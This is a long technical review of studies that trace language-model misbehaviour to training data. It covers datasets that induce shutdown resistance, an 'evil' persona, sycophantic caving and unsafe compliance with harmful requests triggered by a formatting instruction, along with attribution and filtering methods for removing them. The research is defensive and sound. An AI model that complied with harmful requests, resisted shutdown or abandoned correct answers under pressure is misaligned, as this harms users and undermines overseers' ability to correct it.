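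Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search for ordinary-looking datasets whose effects readers would not expect. Each dataset has about 150 prompts and responses. The search found 6,575 datasets that made a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if it lived in the 19th century. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it answered criticism with repeated apologies.

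Twenty-one machine learning researchers read some of these datasets and chose from the eight behaviours. Many datasets cause more than one behaviour, so Ye and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the dataset caused that behaviour.

| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour the search had aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
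| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |

The first column overstates everyone's skill because about 67% of the datasets in the study made the model resist shutdown. Always giving that answer would have scored higher than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol also usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. The second column is a stricter test, and GPT-5.6 Sol still does far better than guessing on it.

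These figures could underestimate auditors, since the search favoured datasets that language models found hard to read correctly. But the auditors knew that the dataset had one of eight effects, which they wouldn't know in practice. When another model could make any four guesses, none matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets in the full collection. Some datasets also failed to produce their effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again, so the answers used for scoring are a little unreliable.

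In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters for a probability instead of a choice. The forecasters estimated how likely training a given model on a given dataset was to increase a given fault, such as deception or sycophancy. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults, which the researchers measured with multiple-choice questions. Frontier models that only read a sample of the data reached AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, and some did no better than guessing.

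A more structured forecaster reached 0.801 on unseen models and datasets. One language model inspects the data and writes a report on harmful patterns, and another rates how consistently the data would push a model towards each fault. A simple statistical model then combines the ratings with how common the fault usually is and how often the target model already shows it. The forecast depends almost entirely on the highest rating for any fault, so it is better understood as a test of whether the data is broadly corrupting than as a way to trace one behaviour to its cause.

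Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. All four models showed fewer faults on the multiple-choice questions when trained on the filtered data than on the unfiltered data, but the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the filtered data increased misbehaviour by 0.09 and the unfiltered data by 0.13, a difference within the margin of error.

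It is unclear how well any of this would work for preference data. An auditor of supervised data can ask what would happen if a model imitated the responses. In a preference pair, both responses may look harmless, and the auditor would have to notice a slight but consistent difference between them across thousands of pairs. A small test is already possible, because Ye and colleagues count 21 preference datasets from earlier work with known side effects, including an evil persona and a preference for a particular animal.

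## Removing the suspected pairs and retraining: unsafe compliance in OLMo 2

When developers introduce a fault by accident, there is no list of planted pairs to check an attribution against, so the best available test is to remove the suspected pairs and retrain the model. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this about 40 times in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, using the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. This was possible because AllenAI, the institute that develops the OLMo models, publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

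### An accidental fault

OLMo 2's preference dataset contains 378,341 pairs. For each prompt, AllenAI collected responses from several models in a pool of 20, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The highest-graded response became the chosen one, and a random one of the others became the rejected one.

After DPO, the model sometimes complies with a harmful request if the user adds a harmless formatting instruction. Xiao and Aranguri measured this on 120 such prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They sampled 100 responses to each prompt, had GPT-5-mini rate them for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and counted any score above 50 as harmful. The SFT checkpoint almost never complied. The DPO model gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter version about 25%. The rate stayed low without the formatting instruction. Since DPO is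 the only training stage between the SFT checkpoint and the DPO model, the behaviour must have emerged then.

A human annotator agreed with GPT-5-mini's labels on 90.6% of 500 responses, half of which GPT-5-mini had labelled harmful. That is good enough for comparing models, but the absolute rates of harmful responses are less reliable. GPT-5-mini labelled over 90% of the test responses harmless, so if one in twenty of those labels were wrong, the true harmful rate would be more than 4 percentage points higher.

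### Ranking pairs by activation differences

The method works with activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it reads a text. It takes four steps.

1. For a prompt $p$ that shows the behaviour, take a response $r_0$ from the SFT checkpoint and a response $r_1$ from the DPO model. Feed both to the SFT checkpoint and average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each response, which gives $\bar a(p, r_0)$ and $\bar a(p, r_1)$. The behaviour vector is the difference:

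$$v_p = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0)$$

2. Average the behaviour vectors of many such prompts to get the probing vector $\bar v$.

3. For each preference pair, feed the chosen and rejected responses to the same checkpoint and compute the datapoint vector:

$$v_d = \bar a(x, y_w) - \bar a(x, y_l)$$

4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between $v_d$ and $\bar v$.

DPO pushes the model from the rejected response towards the chosen one, so a pair that pushes in the same direction as the change in behaviour probably contributed to it. The score requires no gradients, but it has a similar weakness to LESS because it ignores how well the model already ranks a pair.

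To build the probing vector, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4.1 write 8,000 harmful requests. They sampled 100 responses to each request, with and without a formatting instruction, from both checkpoints. They kept the 150 requests for which GPT-5-mini scored responses above zero only when they came from the DPO model with the instruction. These requests are separate from the 120 test prompts, so they avoid the overlap in the relabelling test by Min and colleagues.

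They also added the probing vector to the SFT checkpoint's activations at layer 20 while it answered. Harmful responses rose from 0% to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on prompts without one. The vector therefore captures both the behaviour and its trigger. This gives some support to the ranking, but a vector can bring out a behaviour without matching the pairs that taught it.

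*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the same researchers' post for the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the five highest-ranked pairs. Four prompts ask for crude or sexual comic writing, and one asks for a poem mocking somebody's looks. In all five pairs, the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. The five lowest-ranked pairs show the reverse. In one of them, the chosen response refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. Xiao and Aranguri call pairs like the first five mislabelled, but many developers would agree about only some of them.

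### Finding the behaviour without naming it

The same vectors can help a developer who doesn't yet know what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and random training pairs, and used activations from all layers to compute the similarity between each prompt and each pair. They put the results in a matrix, with prompts as rows and pairs as columns, and used hierarchical clustering to place similar rows together and similar columns together. A block of high similarity suggests a behaviour and the training pairs that led to it, and a person reads examples from the block to identify the behaviour.

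In a sample of 350 prompts and 350 pairs, the blocks included bold headings, longer replies to greetings, and compliance with harmful requests. The researchers confirmed the stylistic changes by measuring them separately. The DPO model used about six bold markers per response, up from about one, and its replies to greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34. Similar blocks appeared in other random samples.

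The harmful prompts aligned positively with pairs in which the chosen response complied, and negatively with pairs in which it refused. Some pairs in the dataset therefore encouraged refusal while others encouraged compliance, and on these prompts the pairs encouraging compliance had the stronger effect.

The paper says that this clustering revealed the formatting trigger, but the researchers explain in the blog post that they first noticed the behaviour from the format of certain LMSYS prompts. They add that they don't claim clustering alone would find it again. The cluster mixes prompts that contain a formatting instruction with harmful requests in general. A developer could learn from it that DPO had weakened refusals, but would still have to find the trigger.

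Clustering also found a group of harmful role-play prompts in OLMo 3. When Xiao and Aranguri ran those prompts again, the SFT checkpoint gave harmful responses 39.3% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 70.0%. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because the clustering used responses on which the two checkpoints already differed.

### Removing the top-ranked pairs

For the main test, Xiao and Aranguri removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They compared the probing vector with an adapted version of LESS, which ranks pairs by gradient similarity, and with an LLM judge. The judge, GPT-5-mini, rated the toxicity of every response, and they ranked pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. With the full dataset, it was 7.63%.

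| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |

All three methods beat random removal at every size, so the pairs that they select did contribute to the behaviour as a group.

In the table, the best method depends on how many pairs are removed. The LLM judge is ahead at 3,000 pairs, LESS at 12,000 and the probing vector at 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri emphasise the last column, where the probing vector cuts the rate by 63%. A developer who wants to delete as little as possible would look at the first column, where the judge cuts it by 54% with a tenth as many deletions.

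LESS performs worse when 30,000 pairs are removed than when 12,000 are. The larger set contains the smaller one, so removing a further 18,000 pairs raised the rate from 3.10% to 5.78%. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient similarity becomes noisy further down the ranking. Noise alone would explain the rise only if many of those 18,000 pairs had been reducing the behaviour, or if random variation in the training run had increased it.

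The study trained only one model per setting, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The random rows give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Removing 3,000 random pairs cuts less than 1% of the data, and removing 30,000 cuts only 8%, so these models should behave much like the one trained on everything. Their rates still range from 6.67% to 8.18%. A 0.2-point difference between two methods is therefore not meaningful, and the probing vector's 0.75-point lead over the judge at 30,000 pairs could also disappear with another seed. The drop from about 7% to about 3% is too large, and too consistent across methods, to be due to chance.

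The published error margins don't cover this variation. Xiao and Aranguri report 95% intervals from resampling the test prompts, usually 0.2 to 0.5 points either side, which at best describe how one trained model would do on other prompts. Even for that they look too narrow. They are about as wide as you'd expect from 12,000 unrelated responses, but the test has only 120 prompts, and responses to the same prompt tend to have the same outcome; the blog post prints one prompt on which the DPO model complied 95% of the time. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual rates because every model was tested on the same prompts.

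### Swapping the labels instead

Because the top-ranked pairs seemed mislabelled, the researchers also tried swapping the chosen and rejected responses in each pair instead of deleting it.

| Ranking | 3,000 pairs swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| LLM judge | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Probing vector | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

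The 1.66% in the last row is the lowest rate from any edit to individual pairs, 78% below the baseline of 7.63%. But swapping 30,000 random labels lowers the rate to 4.96%, so about half of the improvement doesn't depend on attribution. The gain from knowing which pairs to swap is better measured from 4.96% than from the baseline.

Random swaps probably help because they undo part of DPO. The table below compares general performance on GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions) and XSTest, which here measures how often a model wrongly refuses a safe request.

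| Model | GSM8K | IFEval | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 53.8% | 65.2% | 14.4% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 72.5% | 70.9% | 6.8% |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 72.0% | 70.6% | 8.8% |
| 30,000 removed, probing vector | 72.9% | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| 30,000 random labels swapped | 68.5% | 73.5% | 10.8% |
| 30,000 swapped, probing vector | 68.2% | 73.7% | 11.2% |

Removing pairs has no clear effect on mathematics or instruction following. Swapping their labels lowers the mathematics score by about 4 points and increases wrongful refusals, by almost the same amount whether the pairs are random or carefully chosen. In both respects the model moves back towards the SFT checkpoint, which also complied less with harmful requests. So the side effects come from reversing 8% of the labels and would occur with any ranking method.

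For all three methods, swapping the top 3,000 pairs reduced unsafe compliance much less than removing them. This is puzzling because if those pairs taught the model to comply, reversing them should teach it to refuse, and so help at least as much as deleting them. At 12,000 pairs, swapping by the probing vector did worse than swapping at random, but at 30,000 the rate suddenly fell to 1.66%. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of corrected pairs to overcome the remaining bad ones. That could explain why small swaps had a weak effect, but not why deletion worked better. Repeated runs would help here, too.

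### The $30 ranking

Scoring the whole dataset with the probing vector took 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor, or about $30 at $2.50 an hour. LESS took 128 hours ($320), and the LLM judge cost $500 in fees. Xiao and Aranguri describe their method as more than ten times cheaper than both, once the vector exists.

Building it required GPT-5-mini to rate 3.2 million responses, with 100 responses from each of two checkpoints to each of two versions of 8,000 requests. The judge ranking required ratings for only about 757,000 responses. At the same price per rating, the preparation would have cost around $2,100, on top of the computation for generating the responses. LESS also needed this preparation because it used the same 150 requests as its target set, but the LLM judge did not.

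A judge may therefore be the cheapest option overall for a single behaviour that it can recognise by reading. Probing vectors make more sense for a developer who already has examples of the behaviour, or who wants to investigate many behaviours, because the datapoint vectors can be reused, like the compressed gradients of Min and colleagues. Retraining costs extra in every case.

### Which response-writing models were responsible?

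AllenAI recorded which model wrote each response, so Xiao and Aranguri could calculate, for each of the 20 models, what share of its chosen responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. If the ranking were unrelated to which model wrote the response, every model's share would be about 0.8%. Ranking with the probing vector gave shares of 1.87% for InternLM-2.5-20B, 1.39% for InternLM-2.5-7B, 1.26% for Gemma-2-27B and 1.16% for Gemma-2-9B. Together these four models wrote 46% of the chosen responses in the top 3,000, compared with 26% in the full dataset.

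For each ranking method, the researchers then dropped every pair in which either response came from one of the four most over-represented models, and retrained. They also tried a "vector bank", which compares a pair with each of the 150 behaviour vectors and keeps the highest similarity. The paper gives the number of chosen responses from each model but not the number of pairs removed, so the third column gives a minimum for the pairs removed, calculated by adding up the chosen responses.

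| Ranking | Models removed | Pairs removed, at least | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing vector | InternLM-2.5-20B, InternLM-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B | 99,004 | 2.33% |
| Vector bank | InternLM-2.5-20B, InternLM-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-27B, GPT-4o | 92,622 | 1.17% |
| LESS | InternLM-2.5-1.8B, InternLM-2.5-7B, Yi-6B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat | 49,159 | 3.28% |
| LLM judge | Yi-6B-Chat, Tulu-2-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, MPT-7B-8K-Chat | 32,099 | 3.03% |

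The vector bank's rate of 1.17% is the lowest in the study, 85% below the baseline, and the mathematics score didn't suffer. But this edit was also by far the least selective. It removed at least a quarter of the dataset, and around 40% if the four models wrote a similar share of the rejected responses. Removing 30,000 pairs at random, or 8% of the data, made little difference, but nobody tested removing 40% at random.

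The study did not test removing four models at random, so it is hard to say that the chosen models were responsible. The probing vector and the LLM judge picked two sets with no model in common, and removing either set cut the rate by more than half. Perhaps at least eight models contribute to the behaviour. Or perhaps removing almost any four would have helped, for instance because the behaviour depends on having enough pairs of a certain kind. The vector bank gave the best result here, which is also odd because it had been one of the weakest methods for removing individual pairs (4.52% after 30,000).

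GPT-4o's grading may also have contributed to the unsafe compliance. A pair can teach compliance only if one model complied, another refused, and GPT-4o graded the compliant response higher. A rubric that rewards appropriate refusals might have ranked the refusal higher for the same responses, but the study did not test one. Dropping the four models worked, which is enough for a developer who only wants a safer dataset, but the results don't establish that InternLM or Gemma caused the problem.

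### Concept Influence and persona vectors

Earlier work had also used activation directions to filter data. In 2025, a team including Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits such as sycophancy or "evil". The team used them to predict how fine-tuning data would shift a model's personality and to flag the examples that would cause the shift. With persona vectors, the user has to name the trait first, whereas Xiao and Aranguri take their vector from whatever changed between two checkpoints.

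Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connect such filters to influence functions. Ordinary influence scores can favour training examples that merely share words with the target example. Concept Influence therefore replaces the target loss with a direction $v$ in the activations:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

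Here $a(x_{\text{test}})$ is the model's activation on a test example, $\ell(z)$ is the loss on training example $z$, and $H$ is the Hessian, as before. Two simplifications make this fast to compute. One ignores the curvature by treating $H$ as the identity matrix. The other assumes that an update which moves the activations on the training example moves them in the same way on the test example. Up to scale, this leaves

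$$v^\top\big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

where $y$ is the training response and $y'$ is what the model would have written itself. This is the "projection difference" that persona vectors use. The datapoint vector of Xiao and Aranguri has the same form, with the rejected response in place of $y'$, so a preference pair comes with its own comparison and the model needn't generate one. The derivation makes the method less arbitrary than it might seem, but the assumption about activations is a strong one, and the derivation is for the supervised loss rather than DPO.

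Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They mixed good and bad examples in equal parts, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. In their main experiment, Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The simpler projections did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice, but were unreliable when the two differed, as with wrong answers to mathematics problems. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, the projection difference took 142 seconds, and a version that leaves out $y'$ took 57 seconds.

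The same team also fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the full dataset raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and an "evil" score from 0.5 to about 2.3, on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that scored safest under the simplest projection gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. All of these results make it more plausible that activation directions can find harmful training examples. But they come from supervised data, where each example has only one response, so they don't test whether the difference between two responses is the right thing to measure.

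### Other datasets and other behaviours

Xiao and Aranguri tested their attributions by retraining for only one behaviour in one model family, which they acknowledge as the main limitation. There is some evidence that other preference data also rewards unsafe compliance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in a model's activations that distinguish chosen from rejected responses in Dolci, OLMo 3's preference dataset. They found pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and Llama-3.1-8B's safety score fell after DPO on Dolci. Across all the concepts, the difference between chosen and rejected responses closely predicted the change in the model's responses ($R^2 = 0.9$), although the team measured that change on prompts from Dolci itself.

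Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports the same loss of safety after DPO on the Tülu 3 data. It also reports that targeted changes to the data or the training prevented this loss while keeping most of the benchmark gains. This is a company post that promotes a product built on the method. Aranguri is also an author of both later works, so although the finding has been extended to other models and datasets, no independent team has yet reproduced it.

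The best outside test of filtering is less encouraging. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 on about 25,000 supervised examples and tried to remove seven behaviours by filtering the data. These included using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with an LLM judge, a trained probe, gradient-based influence and a variant of the activation method, then removed the top 10% or 25%. For almost every behaviour, filtering worked no better than removing examples at random.

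All four methods beat random removal when Rosser and Lee tested them on a planted mixture of 6,000 harmful financial examples and 6,000 harmless conversations. They removed half the data and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers. The rate was 18.7% with no removal and 13.9% with random removal. It fell to 12.2% with gradient-based influence, 6.1% with the activation method, 2.7% with the probe and zero with the LLM judge. Supervised examples have no rejected response, so the activation method compared the same text before and after fine-tuning, and its results may not carry over to preference pairs.

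They attribute the failures to the model having already picked up most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, as parts of a general assistant character that almost any chat data can bring out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them. Refusal was the clear exception. It did not increase with coding data alone, but it appeared once they added the top-ranked examples, and filtering those examples reduced it.

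Compliance with harmful requests is the opposite of refusal, so Xiao and Aranguri may have picked one of the few behaviours that developers can remove by deleting a modest number of examples. But when Blank and colleagues applied the same method to sycophancy in OLMo 3, removing up to 60,000 preference pairs had little effect.

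## Swapping whole sources and retraining: sycophancy in OLMo 3

Removing individual preference pairs did little to reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3, but changing the teacher models, which wrote the responses, had a very large effect. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts, replaced the teachers and retrained, which makes their study one of the few controlled tests of a source of preference data. Their results leave little doubt that the teachers influence how sycophantic the student becomes, but it is less clear which property of the teachers is responsible.

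### Giving in to pushback

Blank and colleagues use a two-turn conversation to measure sycophantic agreement. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The user then objects, for example with "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The sycophantic agreement rate is the percentage of correct answers that the model changes to incorrect ones, averaged over 1,000 questions and 11 wordings of the objection. All 49 models in the study answer every question correctly at first, so the questions are easy, and a model can't score badly just because it knows less.

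After DPO, how often OLMo 3 gave in depended heavily on the wording of the objection, from never for one of the 11 objections to 92% of the time for another. None of the 11 suggests a different answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a specific wrong answer, but left them out of their main results. On those six, the SFT checkpoint already gave in 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the DPO model. So DPO made the model more likely to drop a correct answer when the user offers no alternative, but the SFT checkpoint had almost no room to get worse when the user suggested a wrong one.

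### Training on each part of the data

The OLMo 3 preference data includes 125,000 delta-learning pairs (Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B), 125,000 GPT-judged pairs and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models, divides the conversations equally into "self-talk" and "synthetic context".

Blank and colleagues retrained from the SFT checkpoint on each of the two large parts separately to find out which part made the model sycophantic.

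| Training after the SFT checkpoint | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all three parts | 31.6% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |

(The paper's main text gives 35% for the delta-learning pairs. The 38.1% comes from its appendix, which lists every run.)

Training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised the model's sycophancy rate by 25.6 points, and training on the GPT-judged pairs alone raised it by 8.6. The full dataset raised it by only 19.1 points, so the GPT-judged pairs must have diluted the effect of the delta-learning pairs. The two separate rises can't be read as shares of the full dataset's rise, because together they exceed it. Dropping the delta-learning pairs would have left the rate at about 21%, which is the useful comparison for a developer. The later reinforcement learning stage hardly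 changed the rate.

### How a student can exceed both teachers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is as good as what it already writes. Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote an average of 5.9 per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both responses left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

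The model had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond both examples. Similarly, Qwen3-32B gives in to 13.6% of objections and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, but the student trained on pairs of their responses gave in to 38.1%, nearly three times Qwen3-32B's rate. An auditor who looked only at the chosen responses, or only at the model that wrote them, would have expected much less sycophancy.

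### Sixteen pairs of teachers

To test whether the teachers' sycophancy predicts the student's, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on the same delta-learning prompts, with responses from other pairs of Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. Their predictor comes from the mathematics of DPO. Suppose teacher $C$ writes every chosen response and teacher $R$ every rejected one. Given two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, one from each teacher, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one are

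$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that each teacher writes $y$. The score that reproduces these odds in the Bradley-Terry model is $\ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$, so training favours whatever $C$ is much more likely to write than $R$. Blank and colleagues approximate this for sycophancy with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the teachers' sycophantic agreement rates. For the original pair the rates differ 22.5-fold, and $\ln 22.5$ is about 3.1. Two equally sycophantic teachers would get zero. The approximation is loose, since the training prompts hardly ever include a user who objects to a correct answer.

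The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). A selection of the pairs shows both the pattern and the exceptions, with each teacher's own rate in brackets.

| Wrote the chosen responses | Wrote the rejected responses | $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | +3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | +2.2 | 36.5% |
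| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | +0.5 | 13.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | +0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | +0.2 | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | +0.1 | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

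The first and last rows are the strongest evidence in the study. With the original labels, the student's rate was 38.1% (35% in the main text). Reversing the two teachers' roles lowered it to 0.6%, about 12 points below the SFT checkpoint. Both runs used the same prompts and models, so the difference must come from which teacher's responses counted as better. Each pair has only one trained student, but randomness in training is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

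Reversing the labels does not fix sycophancy, though. The student still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer. The reversal also trained it to write like a very small model. Its MMLU accuracy dropped from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because a fifth of its answers reached the length limit without giving a readable letter. Only about half of the readable answers were correct.

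### Sycophancy, size or ability?

Larger models are usually more capable and, as Blank and colleagues point out, often more sycophantic. A student could therefore become more sycophantic because of some difference between a large teacher and a small one other than their sycophancy. To limit confounding, the researchers took both teachers in each pair from the same family. This removes differences between companies' models, but not differences in size or ability. The researchers don't report how well size or ability would predict the students' sycophancy rates, but their appendix gives enough numbers to calculate this using the original pair and the 15 new ones.

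| Predictor of the student's sycophancy | $R^2$, all 16 pairs | $R^2$, the 10 pairs without Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Log-ratio of the teachers' sizes | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Difference in the teachers' MMLU accuracy | 0.80 | 0.41 |

Across all the pairs, the teachers' size and ability each predict the student's sycophancy at least as well as the teachers' own sycophancy does. Without Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest teacher and by far the least sycophantic, the teachers' sycophancy is the worst predictor of the three. Ten pairs are too few to rank the predictors confidently, but the published correlation depends heavily on that one model.

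In two families, the smaller teacher is the more sycophantic one, so the explanations predict opposite results. With OLMo 2, the student was more sycophantic when the smaller, more sycophantic teacher wrote the chosen responses (17.9% against 11.9%). With Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, it was more sycophantic when the larger, slightly less sycophantic teacher wrote them (24.5% against 6.6%). The second gap is about three times the first, and it is hard to explain by the teachers' sycophancy because their rates are almost the same.

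In the original pair, Qwen3-0.6B, the supposedly firm teacher, gives in 59.1% of the time when the user names a wrong answer, slightly more often than Qwen3-32B (54.0%). Blank and colleagues say that leaving out these objections doesn't affect their findings, which concern relative sycophancy, and that the order of the models mostly stays the same. But the order reverses for this pair, which is the one behind OLMo 3's data. Perhaps Qwen3-0.6B just repeats its answer unless the user supplies another one. If so, the student could have learned from Qwen3-32B a general tendency to act on the user's latest message, which is normally a good quality in an assistant.

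Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, and suggest that having a judge pick from a large pool of models is a realistic way to do that. But Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B would pass a check for similar levels, and putting the larger one on the chosen side raised the student's rate from 12.5% to 24.5%. A better test of the explanation would use two copies of one model as teachers, with one copy fine-tuned to give in more often, so that their size and general ability would be nearly equal.

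### Other students and other training methods

Changing the preference data also made Tülu 3 more sycophantic, so the effect is not peculiar to OLMo 3. Tülu 3 starts from a different base model, Llama 3.1, and a GPT judge selected all its preference pairs from the responses of a pool of models. Its official DPO stage lowered sycophantic agreement from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues then regenerated the responses to the same prompts with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO on the new pairs raised the rate to 27.0%. Training the Tülu checkpoint on OLMo 3's preference data raised it to 28.6%.

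However, it is limited to the same kind of objection. When the user named a wrong answer, the Tülu SFT checkpoint gave in 71.4% of the time. The rate fell to 61.2% after DPO on the official data and to 59.7% after DPO on the regenerated pairs. The delta-learning pairs lowered the rate even though it had plenty of room to rise here, unlike with OLMo 3.

Blank and colleagues also tried six other methods that learn from both chosen and rejected responses: KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO. The students' rates ranged from 32.4% to 44.5%, at or above the 31.6% of ordinary DPO. Some of these figures are unreliable. The student with the highest rate, trained with a version of APO, failed to give a readable second answer in almost half of the conversations. But ORPO gave 44.1% with hardly any unreadable answers, so the overall result doesn't depend on the unreliable figures.

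Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised sycophancy by almost 9 points, to 21.3%, which is less than half of the rise under DPO. Most of the effect therefore depends on the contrast with the rejected responses.

### No guilty pairs

The data contains no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn conversations, and a keyword search followed by a model's review found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those, the user typically asks for an update to something the model missed, and both responses comply.

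The labels do not appear to reward agreement in general. Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 score how strongly each response endorses the user's stance, without telling it which response was chosen. Agreement appeared in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response endorsed a false claim, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a true claim. An auditor relying on these labels would have predicted that the model would correct its users more.

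Removing the pairs that a probing vector ranked highest didn't help either, even when 60,000 were removed. Blank and colleagues had altered the method slightly, taking the DPO responses' activations from the DPO model instead of the SFT checkpoint. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, went back to the SFT checkpoint for everything. Removing 30,000 pairs then reduced sycophancy more than it had with the altered vector, but the reduction was still small. The words that activated their probe most looked no different from those that activated a random probe. Their language model judge flagged sycophancy in less than 1% of the data, and in more rejected responses than chosen ones.

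The other ranking method that Blank and colleagues tried, logit-linear selection, works from a system prompt that describes the behaviour. Theirs told the model to yield to social pressure and change its answer when somebody disputes it. The method measures how much this prompt $s$ raises the log-probability of each response:

$$\Delta(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x, s) - \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

A pair's weight is $\Delta$ for the chosen response minus $\Delta$ for the rejected one, divided by their combined length. Pairs with high weights should push the student towards acting as if it always had the system prompt.

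The researchers trained students on either the 25,000 delta-learning pairs with the highest weights or 25,000 random ones. With OLMo 3's own training settings, the two students were equally sycophantic. With the settings recommended for the method, the selected pairs increased sycophancy by less than 3 points. Removing the selected pairs from the dataset had no useful effect. The method worked on the Tülu 2.5 data, an older mixture that includes Anthropic-HH and posts from Stack Exchange, so the system prompt and the code were probably not at fault. Blank and colleagues think it worked there because that mixture doesn't come from delta learning. The mixture also combines very different sources, so there are more differences for a ranking to pick up than among 125,000 pairs from the same two models.

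They conclude that the signal is diffuse, with each pair contributing a little. Their experiment with random subsets of the delta-learning pairs fits this:

| Delta-learning pairs used | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
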